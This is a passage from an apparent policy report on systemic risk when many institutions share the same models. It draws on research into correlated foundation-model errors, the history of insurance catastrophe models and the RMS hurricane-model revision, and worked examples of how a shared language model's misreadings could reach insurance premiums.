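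Two other tests in the paper did compare errors case by case. In one, Li and colleagues fine-tuned the eight language models on the same financial news sentences. The language models' errors were more widely correlated than those of different types of image classifier, even though the language models came from several developers.

In the other test, the researchers trained eight models of one type to predict house prices in California, leaving a different variable out of each. The models' errors were all moderately to strongly correlated, most strongly among models that kept location and income, the best predictors of price. An insurer that adds its own variable to public data may therefore change its errors very little unless that variable predicts losses well.

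None of these tests compares two versions of one foundation model, fine-tuned separately for two institutions, on the same cases. The closest evidence comes from *Hidden Clones* (2026), which compared 17 models that read both images and text. The average correlation between two models' question-by-question results was 0.67 within a family and 0.53 across families, so most of the correlation was present even without a shared family. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) likewise found that using models from different families lowers the correlation of their errors but doesn't remove their shared blind spot.

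Theory gives a clearer picture of what two institutions might inherit. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, consider k tools that different institutions fine-tune independently. Let q_B be the chance that a tool built on base model B gets a particular case wrong. Then

P(all k wrong, one shared base) = average of (q_B)^k

P(all k wrong, separate bases) = (average of q_B)^k

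The first probability can never be lower than the second, and it is higher whenever some base models are worse on that case than others. Suppose one base model in ten has a blind spot for burned slopes. Tools built on it fail there 80% of the time, and tools built on any other base fail 2% of the time, so the average is 9.8%. Three tools on separate bases all fail about 0.09% of the time, compared with 5.1% for three tools on a shared base. (This assumes that different developers' blind spots are unrelated, which the evidence on separately built models makes doubtful.)

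Cohen and colleagues note that repeating the fine-tuning with the same kind of data would not generally remove such a blind spot. Fine-tuning on enough records from burned slopes might remove it, because that could lower the 80% figure.

### Similar text and similar errors

Much of the research on shared models concerns how similar their writing is. Output homogenization is the narrowing of the range of answers when many users or deployments draw on the same or similar models. The best-known evidence comes from *Artificial Hivemind* by Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025). They collected about 26,000 real requests with no single right answer, chose 100, and had more than 70 models answer each one 50 times. The paper reports results for 25 of the models in detail.

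They compared answers using an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. Two texts with identical lists have a similarity of 1. In 79% of cases, a single model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between two different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen wrote the same motto, word for word, for a social media page.

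These scores are high partly because the answers share a topic. Random pairs of answers to different requests, which score between 0.1 and 0.2, have no topic in common, as Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*. They looked at answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs typically scored about 0.7, and between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8, compared with 61% of all same-request pairs in one of the original tests. The original answers are therefore more similar than a shared topic alone would explain, but by much less than the comparison with random pairs suggests. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* describes its random pairs as a reference for the scale and not as a matched baseline.

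There is also no human baseline. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, and a thousand human writers might do so about as often as the models. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three of the requests, but suspected that a language model had written most of the answers they received.

In their prompt experiment, rewording the request made the answers more varied by the embedding measures, but the effective number of distinct ideas rose only from 3.3 to about 4, a rise that could be due to chance. An institution that rewrites its prompts may get more varied wording without many more ideas.

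Researchers disagree about what makes the models' answers so alike. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) cites a series of studies that trace the similarity mainly to post-training, the stage in which a developer turns a raw model into an assistant. Fortier and colleagues found that answers were already very similar after the first step of post-training, and that certain prompts brought out the same similarity in raw models. If they are right, an institution could not avoid the problem by post-training a raw model itself.

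Similar text does not prove similar errors. Two flood reports can use mostly the same phrases but give different water levels, or give the same wrong level in different words. Similarly, in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) found that entries to contests on Kaggle, a data science website, have become more alike in their literal code, but found no evidence that the approaches behind them have.

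Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested whether differences between 38 models' answers to 100 open-ended requests predicted which models would give the same wrong answers on ten sets of test questions. They measured differences in meaning with embeddings. They measured differences in structure by how much more two answers shrink when a program compresses them together instead of separately, after adjusting for length and the mix of characters.

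Pairs that differed more in structure shared fewer wrong answers on all ten sets, though the link was modest (average partial correlation −0.22). With structural difference held constant, difference in meaning did not predict fewer shared wrong answers. An agency therefore can't assume that two tools will miss different floods just because what they write differs in meaning.

### When a better shared algorithm leaves everyone worse off

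Sharing an algorithm can do harm even when it is better than what it replaces and nothing unusual happens. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved this for a simple model of hiring. Two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates either with its own evaluator or with an algorithm that one vendor offers to both. The algorithm is more accurate than the evaluators, but it gives both firms the same ranking, while the evaluators err independently. The firms hire in random order, each choosing the highest-ranked candidate still available.

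Suppose that two insurers each want to hire a flood analyst. One of the three applicants is outstanding and the other two are equally ordinary. An insurer's own evaluator ranks the outstanding applicant first 60% of the time, and the algorithm does so 70% of the time. When either gets it wrong, the outstanding applicant is equally likely to come second or third. With these invented numbers, an insurer's chance of hiring the outstanding applicant is:

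| | Competitor uses its own evaluator | Competitor uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer uses its own evaluator | 44% | 40.5% |
| Insurer uses the algorithm | 50.5% | 42.5% |

An insurer does better with the algorithm whatever its competitor does, so both adopt it. Each then has a 42.5% chance, down from 44% when both used their own evaluators.

The loss falls on whichever insurer hires second. If the first insurer's evaluator overlooks the outstanding applicant, the second insurer's evaluator judges afresh and picks that applicant 70% of the time. But if the shared algorithm doesn't rank that applicant first, the second insurer has only the same ranking to use and picks the applicant half the time. In this example, the algorithm would make up for the loss if it ranked the outstanding applicant first more than 76% of the time.

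The general theorem is that, for evaluators of any accuracy, there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms will adopt even though it leaves them worse off overall, provided that the rankings meet two conditions. One is that when two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, the first choice in either is better on average than the second choice in the same ranking. The other is that the firm hiring second does better when the firm hiring first ranks less accurately.

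Some standard statistical models of ranking always meet these conditions, but others do not. Under the Plackett-Luce model, which does not, sharing makes no difference. In a case with 15 candidates, the second firm did better with its competitor's ranking than with an equally accurate one of its own. Losses from sharing can also be small. Kleinberg and Raghavan calculated a loss of about 4% in an example with three candidates, and in one with three firms, each firm got 0.551 instead of 0.552. They also constructed cases in which the firms' total benefit turned negative.

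Whether the theorem applies outside hiring depends mainly on whether the institutions compete for something that only one of them can have. Insurers partly do, because usually only one of them covers a given house. If a shared model overrates the house's flood risk, the owner may find no fair price anywhere. But an insurer sets prices for thousands of customers rather than picking one from a list, so the theorem does not apply directly. It applies even less to disaster agencies and economic forecasters, because one agency's having a correct flood map does not stop another from having one. The danger for them is that they lose a check on each other's mistakes.

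The assumption that private evaluators err independently is also doubtful. The COVID-19 forecasters and the student programmers discussed earlier made many of the same errors without sharing a model. Firms lose less by replacing their evaluators with one algorithm when the evaluators' errors are already similar.

### Training models to fail on different cases

Developers could train models to fail on different cases rather than rely on tailoring to make their errors differ. Cohen and colleagues asked how far this is possible when all the models learn from one dataset. They measured the chance that all k models get a given case wrong, while requiring each model to be accurate on its own.

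The simplest method is to split the data. Suppose three models each learn from a separate third of the records, and a model trained on that many records gets a certain case wrong 20% of the time. All three then get it wrong 0.8% of the time (0.2³). However, each model will usually be less accurate than one trained on all the data.

Splitting does not help if the dataset contains none of the relevant cases. Suppose one flood record in 1,000 comes from a burned slope. A dataset of 1,000 records then has a 37% chance of containing no burned slopes, which would leave the models nothing to learn from, and they might all fail there. Reducing that chance below 1% takes about 4,600 records, and reducing it below 0.1% takes about 6,900. Cohen and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, the data must grow at least in proportion to log(1/γ), where γ is the acceptable chance of joint failure. They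 warn that running several models gives a false sense of security on such cases unless the models have independent data.

Other errors come from chance within the training process, such as the random numbers that set a model's starting point. For these, training several models on the same data can help. Cohen and colleagues proved this for learning methods that are replicable, meaning that the same random numbers with a fresh dataset nearly always lead to the same prediction. Let q be the chance that one model gets a case wrong, and ρ the chance that the predictions from two datasets differ. If q is below one half, then for a share of at least 1 − √ρ of all datasets,

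P(all k models wrong) ≤ (2q + √ρ)^k

With q at 10% and ρ at 1%, the limit for three models is 2.7%, and it holds for at least 90% of datasets. Stability produces variety because, if the choice of dataset hardly affects the prediction, most of the remaining error depends on the random numbers, which can be different for each model.

The data needed for this stability grows roughly with 1/ρ², which is 10,000 when ρ is 1%, while splitting among three models takes only three times the data of a single model. Cohen and colleagues therefore consider splitting the better choice unless an institution needs replicability for another reason.

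The results are purely theoretical and cover only yes-or-no questions with a fixed right answer, so they could apply to whether a street will flood but not to how much the damage will cost. Their measure, whether at least one model is right, suits a loan applicant who can try several banks. It is less useful to a resident with three conflicting flood estimates, who has to know which to believe. In the test on Colombian law, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority vote was right on only 84.3%.

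### What difference costs in accuracy

Experiments that combine several models suggest that choosing models for their differences sacrifices little accuracy when the models are about equally good. Tieman and Markou selected groups of five models for their structural differences and compared them with other groups of similar ability. By majority vote, the selected groups gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers and slightly more correct ones. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), a program learned how much weight to give each of 15 models. A model's weight correlated with the independence of its errors (0.48) but almost not at all with its accuracy.

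Combining different types of models can reduce accuracy when some of them are weaker. *HomoEnsNER* (2026) combined models that pick out names in Gujarati text. Adding models of other types lowered the group's performance, apparently because they were worse at Gujarati and the voting could not make up for it.

Separate institutions face a harder choice, because nobody combines their answers. In the river example with a shared flaw, each institution fails in about 5% of cases and all three fail together in about 1%. If they switched to three tools that each failed independently in 10% of cases, all three would fail together in only 0.1% of cases, but at least one would fail in 27%, up from 12%. Each institution's own error rate would double, so one that chooses alone has good reason to keep the shared tool, just as each insurer in the hiring example had good reason to adopt the algorithm.

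## Catastrophe models: an earlier market built on a few shared models

Insurers have already faced the choice between a good shared tool and a more varied market. Since the late 1980s they have used catastrophe models, which estimate losses from hazards such as hurricanes by combining simulated events, exposed property and damage rates. A few vendors supply most of these models, so the history of their use gives some evidence of what happens when many institutions rely on the same estimates.

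### From simulated storms to an annual loss

An insurer can price car accidents from its own claims because it sees thousands of them every year. It may see a severe hurricane in a particular county once in a century, or never, so it needs a catastrophe model as well as its own records. According to *Catastrophe Models, State Regulation, and the National Flood Insurance Program* (Dusseau, 2025), these models have five parts: an event catalogue, hazard, exposure, vulnerability and financial loss.

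The vendor first simulates a large catalogue of possible events and gives each one a yearly frequency. For each event, the model estimates the hazard at every address, such as wind speed or water depth. The insurer supplies exposure data on the location, construction and value of the buildings it insures. The vulnerability part converts the hazard into a mean damage ratio, which the Congressional Research Service's *National Flood Insurance Program Current Rating Structure* defines as the average loss for that kind of building as a percentage of its value. The last part applies deductibles, limits and reinsurance (insurance that insurers buy for themselves).

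The average annual loss is the sum, over all events in the catalogue, of

frequency of the event × what the insurer would pay if it happened

Suppose a house is worth $300,000, the policy has a $5,000 deductible, and the catalogue contains only three floods that reach the house. All the numbers are invented.

| Simulated flood | Chance per year | Damage ratio | Insurer pays | Adds to annual loss |
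|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow | 2% | 10% | $25,000 | $500 |
| Deep | 0.5% | 30% | $85,000 | $425 |
| Extreme | 0.1% | 60% | $175,000 | $175 |
| Total | | | | $1,100 |

To get a premium, the insurer adds its expenses and a charge for the capital it must hold against a catastrophe. If the true chance of the deep flood is 1%, the estimate is $425 too low at every insurer that uses the model for a house like this one.

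The same simulated events also help determine how much capital the insurer holds. Moody's explained in documents for California's regulator that a user can sort the events to produce an exceedance curve, which gives the chance that losses will exceed any given amount. An insurer reads its 1-in-100-year loss from that curve. If the simulated events understate the risk from a type of storm, the insurer charges too little and also holds too little capital to cover the resulting losses.

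### A market with two main vendors

The two largest vendors are AIR Worldwide, now part of Verisk, and RMS, now part of Moody's. The Bermuda Monetary Authority's *Catastrophe Risk Modelling 2024 Report* (2025) covers the largest commercial property insurers in Bermuda, one of the main centres of reinsurance. In 2024, 50% of them used only AIR's model when adding up their exposure, 36.7% used only RMS's, and 13.3% used both.

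Insurers used to combine models more often. *A simulation of the insurance industry* (Heinrich, Sabuco and Farmer, 2019) reproduces earlier results from the same regulator, showing that about 61% of insurers used more than one vendor's model in 2011 and about 41% in 2017. The latest fall, from 30.3% in 2023, is consistent with a drop of only six insurers, from ten to four. About 41% of the insurers also had their own model in 2024.

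Insurers that buy models from different vendors may still make the same assumptions. Nearly three quarters of the insurers in the Bermuda survey used a near-term view of hurricane frequency, which reflects the warm phase of the North Atlantic since the mid-1990s. The Bermuda Monetary Authority warns that if vendor models underestimate losses, the whole industry's capital may suffer.

### What happened when RMS revised its hurricane model

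In February 2011, RMS released version 11 of its United States hurricane model. Insurance Journal's *P/C Insurers Cautious About Adopting New RMS Hurricane Model* (2011) reported that the update raised the model's inland wind speeds, building vulnerability and storm surge losses. Insurers' loss estimates generally rose by 20% to 100%. Some estimates for Texas doubled, while estimates for Florida rose less and those for some coastal portfolios fell. Leader's Edge (2011) reported that the broker Marsh put the extremes at a 50% fall and a 300% rise.

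Nakada (2011), a managing director at RMS, reported in *The impact of RMS v11 on ILS* that the estimated industry-wide 1-in-100-year loss rose by about 50%. The increase annoyed some customers because the insured buildings had not changed. Michael Kerner, an executive at Zurich, complained that "nothing has changed but the model tells me that something has changed".

If version 11 was right, everyone who relied on the previous version without adjusting it had been underestimating the same inland losses. But nobody could be sure it was, because a few hurricane seasons can't test a 1-in-100-year estimate. When AIR revised its own model in 2010, the estimated average annual losses for clients of Guy Carpenter, a reinsurance broker, changed by between −21% and +62%, depending on the client's portfolio.

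The two vendors also disagreed with each other. Liberty Mutual Reinsurance (2012) compared how much their near-term settings raised hurricane landfall rates. For major hurricanes in eastern Florida, RMS's settings raised the rate by 61% and AIR's by 13%.

Rating agencies, which grade how likely a borrower or insurer is to pay, reacted quickly. Standard & Poor's put 17 catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a specified disaster happens, on watch for a possible downgrade. It eventually downgraded 11, and A.M. Best downgraded one. The agencies reassessed only bonds that RMS had originally modelled, so two identical bonds could have different ratings, as Nakada pointed out.

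Bond prices barely moved. Investors had followed a rule of thumb for the yearly return they required above a safe interest rate:

spread = 2 × expected loss + 5%

A bond with an expected loss of 1% therefore paid 7%. Version 11 doubled the expected loss on the average bond. At 2%, the old rule would have required a spread of 9%, but bonds kept trading at about 7%, as if the multiplier had dropped from 2 to 1. Nakada concluded that investors trusted the models to rank bonds by risk but used something else, perhaps intuition or caution, to set the overall price. Nakada was an RMS executive and had reason to present the revision as something the market could absorb, but other accounts also describe a muted response.

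Insurers were slow to respond to RMS version 11. XL Insurance ran its portfolio through version 11 and its own models and found no impact. Guy Carpenter (2012) reported that between April and July 2011, reinsurers had not fully built the change into their prices, and their quotes to insurers varied more. Robert Hartwig of the Insurance Information Institute said the revision was not the driving factor many people had expected in the January 2012 renewals (PropertyCasualty360, *RMS Version 11.0 Impact on Jan. 1 Renewal Rates Noticeable But Not*, 2012).

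Users of the same model therefore do not necessarily respond to a change in the same way. They had other models, their own experience and some discretion over prices, and they adopted the new version at different speeds. But this revision was announced and everyone could examine it, so it is much weaker evidence about the effects of a flaw that nobody has noticed. If version 11 was right, the slow response also left inland policies underpriced for longer.

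### How the Oxford and Amlin report explained shared error

In November 2015, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and the insurer Amlin released a white paper on what they called the systemic risk of modelling. The Oxford Martin School's *Landmark white paper published on systemic risk in insurance models* (2015) reports that the paper had 30 contributors from universities and industry, including staff of RMS, AIR, Standard & Poor's and the Bank of England.

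The Systemic Risk of Modelling Working Party's *Systemic Risk of Modelling in Insurance* argues that insurers buy models from vendors because building their own is so expensive. They then have less reason to maintain their own expertise, and after some years their staff may be unable to challenge the vendor's figures. As a result, the vendor's choices affect many companies. For example, if a model fills in missing building details with the average for the area, it may misjudge the same class of buildings at every insurer that uses it.

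Vendors also build models for places where their customers already have business, which leaves everyone with the same gaps. The working party's example is the 2011 floods in Thailand, which hit many industrial estates on former rice fields at once. Catastrophe models did not account for contingent business interruption, the loss a company suffers when its suppliers have to stop work. The insurance market Lloyd's of London estimated its liability for the floods at £1.4 billion.

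Checking can make estimates more alike without making them more accurate. People look hardest for mistakes in results that surprise them, so an error that produces the expected number tends to go unnoticed. Regulators may also look hardest at surprising results when they approve insurers' models. Managers at insurers have little to gain from an unusual model, since they are less likely to be blamed for a mistake that all their competitors made.

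The working party proposed several remedies:

- Regulators should accept well-justified differences between insurers' estimates.
- The industry should run an exercise that assumes a major flaw in a major model.
- Insurers should add up how much property they cover in one small area, whatever probability the model gives to a disaster there.
- Staff should practise working without the model, as pilots practise manual landings.

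The working party also designed a scorecard on which an insurer rates itself on ten factors. The heaviest weights go to the variety of its models, the variety of its risks and the competitiveness of its markets. The weights came from expert opinion, a simulation and a pilot experiment, because there were too few real failures to learn from. It advised against using the scores for regulation, since companies would learn to game them.

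Heinrich and colleagues later simulated an insurance market to test the value of using different risk models. They ran the simulation 400 times for each of four setups, with firms divided among one, two, three or four models. Every setup had the same catastrophes. The number of events in which more than a tenth of firms went bankrupt fell 63%, from 4,212 with one model to 1,561 with four.

That result depends on the researchers' generous assumption that the models were equally accurate and each underestimated the risk in a different region, so their main faults never overlapped. Real vendors fit their models to much the same historical record, and the working party cautioned that models which differ in many ways may still make the same wrong prediction about an extreme event. In the simulation, a higher safety margin also appeared to matter at least as much as variety. With everyone on one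 model, it reduced the number of large bankruptcy events from 22,486 to 4,212, or by 81%.

### Public programmes that use the same vendors

The National Flood Insurance Program sells most home flood insurance in the United States. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) runs the program and sets premiums under a system called Risk Rating 2.0, which was still in use in August 2025 (FEMA, *Understanding Risk Rating 2.0*, 2025). FEMA's *Risk Rating 2.0 Methodology and Data Sources* (2021), written by the consultancy Milliman, lists three commercial models used for the mainland premiums, from AIR, KatRisk and CoreLogic. FEMA's contractors built other models from the agency's own flood maps, and one of these filled some gaps, such as storm surge outside the mainland.

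Milliman first rescaled each commercial model so that its total expected loss matched a target FEMA had chosen. Rescaling can correct a model that is too low everywhere, but not one that puts the losses in the wrong places. Milliman then chose a figure for each state from the three models and the existing premiums.

Some parts of the calculation relied largely or entirely on KatRisk's model. AIR's inland flood model left out rain from tropical cyclones, so Milliman added an allowance based on KatRisk's. KatRisk's was also the only commercial model used in the separate analysis of areas behind levees, and it supplied the estimates for the extra charge where many policies are close together. A mistake in KatRisk's model could therefore affect premiums even though the programme as a whole uses several models.

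*Validation and Comparison of U.S. Loss Estimates from Catastrophe Flood Models* (Dusseau, Zobel and Schwalm, 2026) gives a different list of the programme's models: Verisk, KatRisk and Moody's RMS. Its figures come from data that FEMA publishes when it buys reinsurance, which probably explains the difference. FEMA and the private reinsurers that share its losses may therefore be using the same vendors to estimate the same flood losses.

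California started allowing wildfire models in rate-setting later than other states. By August 2025, the California Department of Insurance (2025) had completed reviews of three models, from Verisk, Moody's and Karen Clark & Company, and said that insurers could use them in rate filings. Twenty-four other states already accepted the Karen Clark model for rate filings, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

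The California Department of Insurance (2025), in its letter on Verisk's model, described the purpose of its review as identifying the information an insurer must make public when it bases rates on the model. A completed review does not guarantee that a model is accurate. Torres (2025), in *Department of Insurance Allows Insurers to Base Rates on Wildfire Models*, reported that the three models and their methods had not been released to the public as of October 2025.

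### Whether the defences work

Blending models makes each insurer safer, but it can make insurers more alike. Suppose that two models are equally accurate and err independently, each with a typical error (standard deviation) of 20%. An insurer is in trouble if its loss estimate is more than 30% too low. With normally distributed errors, the chances are:

| | Every insurer averages both models | Half the insurers use each model |
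|---|---|---|
| A given insurer is in trouble | 1.7% | 6.7% |
| Exactly half the market is in trouble | 0% | 12.5% |
| The whole market is in trouble | 1.7% | 0.45% |

Averaging cuts each insurer's risk by three quarters and nearly quadruples the chance that all of them are in trouble together. The Oxford and Amlin scorecard would not show this increase in joint risk, because it measures how evenly one insurer spreads its reliance among models. It would give every insurer in the first column the best possible mark for variety and every insurer in the second column the worst.

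Many insurers also form their own view of risk and adjust the vendor's figures to fit it. Lloyd's *Validation of External Cat Models* uses a worked example to show how an insurer might test RMS version 11 for itself. In Bermuda, the average addition insurers made to modelled losses rose from 6.6% in 2020 to 11.9% in 2024. More than half the insurers there estimated the addition instead of calculating it analytically. An addition of 12% would cover only part of a revision like the one in 2011, when many estimates rose by 20% to 100%.

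Florida relies on public review. Its Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology examines the models that insurers may use to set premiums in the state, and the published submissions let outsiders compare them. Dusseau and colleagues did so for flood models. Karen Clark & Company's annual loss for Florida was $0.17 per $1,000 of cover, compared with $1.81 for a public model, $2.20 for the broker Aon's and $2.26 for Verisk's. (These figures are provisional, because the researchers have since reported errors in their data and methods, and the journal is reviewing a major correction.)

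The submissions also contain clues to the cause. The Karen Clark model assumes a building in 15 feet of inland floodwater loses 56.8% of its value, while the other two submitted models assume 72% and 73.7%. This difference is too small to explain a thirteenfold gap by itself, but the Karen Clark model also uses a simpler method to simulate storm surge.

Public review therefore helps people notice when models disagree. There is less evidence that it makes the models more accurate, or that it catches errors they all share. Dusseau and colleagues found that the models FEMA uses for reinsurance came within 4% of the flood programme's average losses since 1978, after adjustment for inflation and growth. But losses since 2000 have been about 36% above that average. Models that agree with each other and with the full record could still all underestimate losses under current conditions.

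### How far the comparison with foundation models goes

Like catastrophe models, foundation models come from a few developers, and their users may gradually lose the ability to check the results. Most of the differences between the two make shared errors harder to manage in foundation models.

A catastrophe model is built only to estimate losses from a particular hazard. Its users can compare the estimate with claims and add a margin if they distrust it. They have no equivalent margin to add when a language model misreads an exclusion in a policy or leaves a street out of a summary of flood reports. AI weather models are closer to catastrophe models in this respect because they predict physical quantities, which users can also check against later measurements.

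Catastrophe models are easier to inspect than foundation models. An analyst with access can change the frequency of one storm or the damage at one water depth and see how the loss changes. A foundation model has no separate event catalogue or damage curve, only billions of weights that all its tasks share. Outsiders often can't examine either kind of model. Dusseau and colleagues, for example, could not explain several of the differences between flood models because they had no access to the software.

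Catastrophe models and foundation models can also differ in how updates reach users. RMS warned its customers for most of a year before it released version 11, and they could run the old and new versions side by side. California's determination on Verisk's model applies to version 4.0.0 for four years, as long as Verisk makes no substantive change. An institution can also keep a foundation model fixed if it runs its own copy. If it uses a vendor's online tool, the vendor may change the underlying model for all its customers on the same day. Insurers adopted the 2011 RMS revision gradually and unevenly, which softened its effect.

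Catastrophe models spread errors among institutions that need similar loss estimates, including insurers, reinsurers, bond investors and public flood programmes. A foundation model can also summarise evacuation plans and help write economic forecasts, so one flaw could affect institutions that would never have bought the same hurricane model.

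## Insurance pricing: how one model's mistake could reach many premiums

In 2026, insurers use foundation models mainly to read documents and handle claims, and typically still set prices with conventional statistics. A shared model's mistake would therefore probably reach premiums indirectly, through the facts about a house or driver that the insurer enters into its pricing formula.

### What insurers use the models for

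The European Union's insurance supervisor, EIOPA (2026), surveyed 347 insurers in 25 countries. Nearly two thirds were using generative AI, though most were still at the trial stage. Of the uses they reported, 64% were internal, such as extracting data from invoices and medical reports or assisting underwriters (the staff who decide whom to insure and on what terms). The rest were for customers, such as chatbots.

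Many of these insurers depend on models that someone else trained. According to DLA Piper's *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance* (2026), 38% used retrieval to give a model their own documents, 21% fine-tuned one, and 27% did neither. Even insurers that want their own tool for a core process tend to adapt a third-party or open-source model.

Edin Imsirovic of the rating agency AM Best described a similar pattern to American regulators in August 2026. According to minutes from NAIC (2026), the association of US state insurance commissioners, insurers typically tell him that they don't use AI in underwriting, or that they monitor it if they do. Those that use it there usually do so to turn unstructured documents into structured data. His evidence comes mostly from conversations, but AM Best's survey of insurers is consistent with it. *Most Insurers Expect AI to Transform Their Business*, in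 Risk & Insurance, reports that 68% named employee productivity as a goal of their AI spending, while 37% named better underwriting for risk selection and pricing.

In earlier NAIC surveys, insurers reported using AI in pricing, but the surveys covered all kinds of AI, including methods much older than language models. Among 194 home insurers, 54% used AI for claims, 47% for underwriting and 35% for rating (calculating premiums), according to InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC*. In 2026, 12 states tested a draft form on which insurers count generative and conventional models separately for each of these tasks.

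A survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority found third-party AI in 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). This figure is similarly limited because it is not specific to insurers, and third-party AI need not be a foundation model.

Some insurers are also building their own models. On 30 June 2026, Travelers (2026), a large American insurer, announced TravelersLLM, a language model for its property and casualty business. Travelers trained it on more than 3 million insurance documents and reports that it beat commercially available models on tens of thousands of insurance questions. If other insurers did the same, their tools' mistakes might vary more from one insurer to the next.

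But Travelers did not say in its announcement whether TravelersLLM was built on another developer's model, and the company uses it alongside the leading general-purpose models. In February 2026, Travelers had launched a voice assistant for car damage claims that runs on OpenAI's models. So an insurer can use its own model for underwriting analysis and still share a supplier with its competitors for claims.

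### From an inspection report to a premium

Insurers usually split the expected cost of a policy into two parts, as Deprez, Verbeke and Verdonck (2026), in *Is TabPFN the Silver Bullet for Insurance Pricing?*, explain:

expected cost per year = expected number of claims per year × average cost of a claim

Insurers typically estimate each part with a generalised linear model (GLM), a form of regression. The model usually multiplies its estimate by a fixed factor for each characteristic of the customer or property.

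*Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (Blier-Wong, 2026) describes how a language model could extract some of the characteristics used in pricing, such as a roof's age, from an inspection report. Suppose a 2026 report mentions a roof from 2004 and gutters from 2021. The model mistakes 2021 for the roof's date and enters an age of 5 years instead of 22. In the insurer's pricing formula, an old roof raises the number of claims by 50% and the average claim by 20%. The numbers in this example are invented.

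| | Correct reading | Misreading |
|---|---|---|
| Roof age | 22 years | 5 years |
| Expected claims per year | 0.075 | 0.05 |
| Average claim | $14,400 | $12,000 |
| Expected cost per year | $1,080 | $600 |

The formula does its arithmetic correctly, but the estimate is 44% too low. If the language model misreads every report that mentions newer gutters, the same thing happens to every such house. (Current models would probably read a sentence this simple correctly, so it stands in for harder material, such as handwritten notes or local building terms.)

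Another insurer that uses the same language model would make the same misreading, but the effect on its price might differ. If its formula adds only 30% for an old roof, its estimate will be 23% too low, so both insurers' prices will still be too low. Blier-Wong writes more generally that insurers' different formulas, customers and fine-tuning can change the financial effect of a shared error, so sharing a model does not make their decisions identical.

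Insurers that use different language models can still share a vendor's tool for the extraction step. Verisk sells tools that tag and transform unstructured data and work with whichever language model the buyer chooses. A bad definition of "roof renewal" in such a tool could affect several insurers.

Human reviewers also misread reports. *LLMs for unstructured claims data* (Lieberthal, 2026), a project for the Casualty Actuarial Society, describes manual extraction as slow and inconsistent across reviewers. That inconsistency has an advantage, because some mistakes raise the price and others lower it, so they partly offset each other. Suppose reviewers misread 10% of roof ages in no particular direction, while a language model misreads only 4% but always mistakes old roofs for new ones. The model makes fewer than half as many mistakes, but they all lower the price, and they affect the same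 kinds of houses at every insurer that uses the model.

### Foundation models for tables

A foundation model could also replace the pricing formula itself. The best-known candidate is TabPFN, a foundation model for tables. Its developers trained it on millions of artificial datasets, each generated from random rules of cause and effect. An insurer would give it a table of past policies and claims along with a new policy, and it would predict the new policy's claims without further training. *TabPFN* (2025), an explanation for statisticians, interprets these predictions as approximate Bayesian inference, which combines prior assumptions with data.

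Deprez and colleagues tested two versions of TabPFN on car insurance data from France (about 678,000 policies) and Belgium (about 163,000). They compared it with a GLM and with XGBoost, a widely used machine learning method that combines many decision trees. The table gives each method's deviance, a measure of how badly its predictions fit the claims, so lower is better. TabPFN's results are for whichever version and setting did best.

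| | GLM | XGBoost | Best TabPFN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of claims, France | 0.296 | 0.344 | 0.343 |
| Number of claims, Belgium | 0.551 | 0.583 | 0.563 |
| Cost of claims, France | 1.755 | 1.598 | 1.654 |
| Cost of claims, Belgium | 2.046 | 2.055 | 2.041 |

The GLM was best at predicting the number of claims. TabPFN was competitive at predicting their cost, where there were far fewer records to learn from, though the results varied a lot between parts of the data.

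TabPFN may have performed worse partly because it has to learn from the data how claims scale with the time a policy ran, while the GLM has this relationship built in. A policy that ran for three months, for example, had only a quarter of a year to produce a claim. TabPFN was also much slower, and its free licence does not allow commercial use, so insurers are unlikely to price large car portfolios with it soon.

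TabPFN may appeal more to insurers with little data. *Scaling Laws, Tabular Data and Actuarial Ratemaking Models* (2026) notes that many portfolios and niche types of cover are small enough for this approach to be useful. Two insurers' errors would probably be most alike in these cases, because with few claims of their own, both would depend mostly on the assumptions TabPFN learned in training.

A weighted average gives a rough idea of the effect. Suppose the model's learned assumptions put the cost of a certain risk 30% too low, while each insurer's own claims data are accurate. If the prediction gives 90% of the weight to the insurer's claims, it will be 3% too low. If it gives them only 20%, it will be 24% too low at every insurer with that weighting. TabPFN has no explicit weight of this kind. Deprez and colleagues tested accuracy, but not whether different insurers' errors would match.

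### Ten insurers and one class of houses

Insurance Day's *AI model homogenisation 'could create systemic risk'* reports fears that pricing models could become too uniform because a handful of foundation models power most AI tools. The effect would depend on how strongly insurers' pricing errors are correlated.

Suppose ten insurers each estimate the expected cost of the same class of houses. Each is right on average, but its errors have a standard deviation of 10%. By the variance formula behind the effective number of models, the standard deviation of the market's average error is

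10% × √((1 + 9ρ) / 10)

where ρ is the correlation between any two insurers' errors. The table assumes that the errors follow a normal distribution.

| Correlation | Typical error of the market average | Chance that the average is more than 15% too low |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2% | about 1 in a million |
| 0.09 | 4.3% | about 1 in 5,000 |
| 0.6 | 8.0% | about 1 in 33 |

When the insurers' errors have a correlation of 0.6, averaging across all ten reduces error about as much as averaging across 1.6 independent insurers. Adding more insurers could never bring the typical error of the average below 7.7%.

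The figure of 0.6 is an assumption, because no study discussed here has measured the correlation between insurers' pricing errors. Kim and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.65 when language models scored résumés, but in that test the model's score was the final result. In pricing, a language model's output is usually one input among many.

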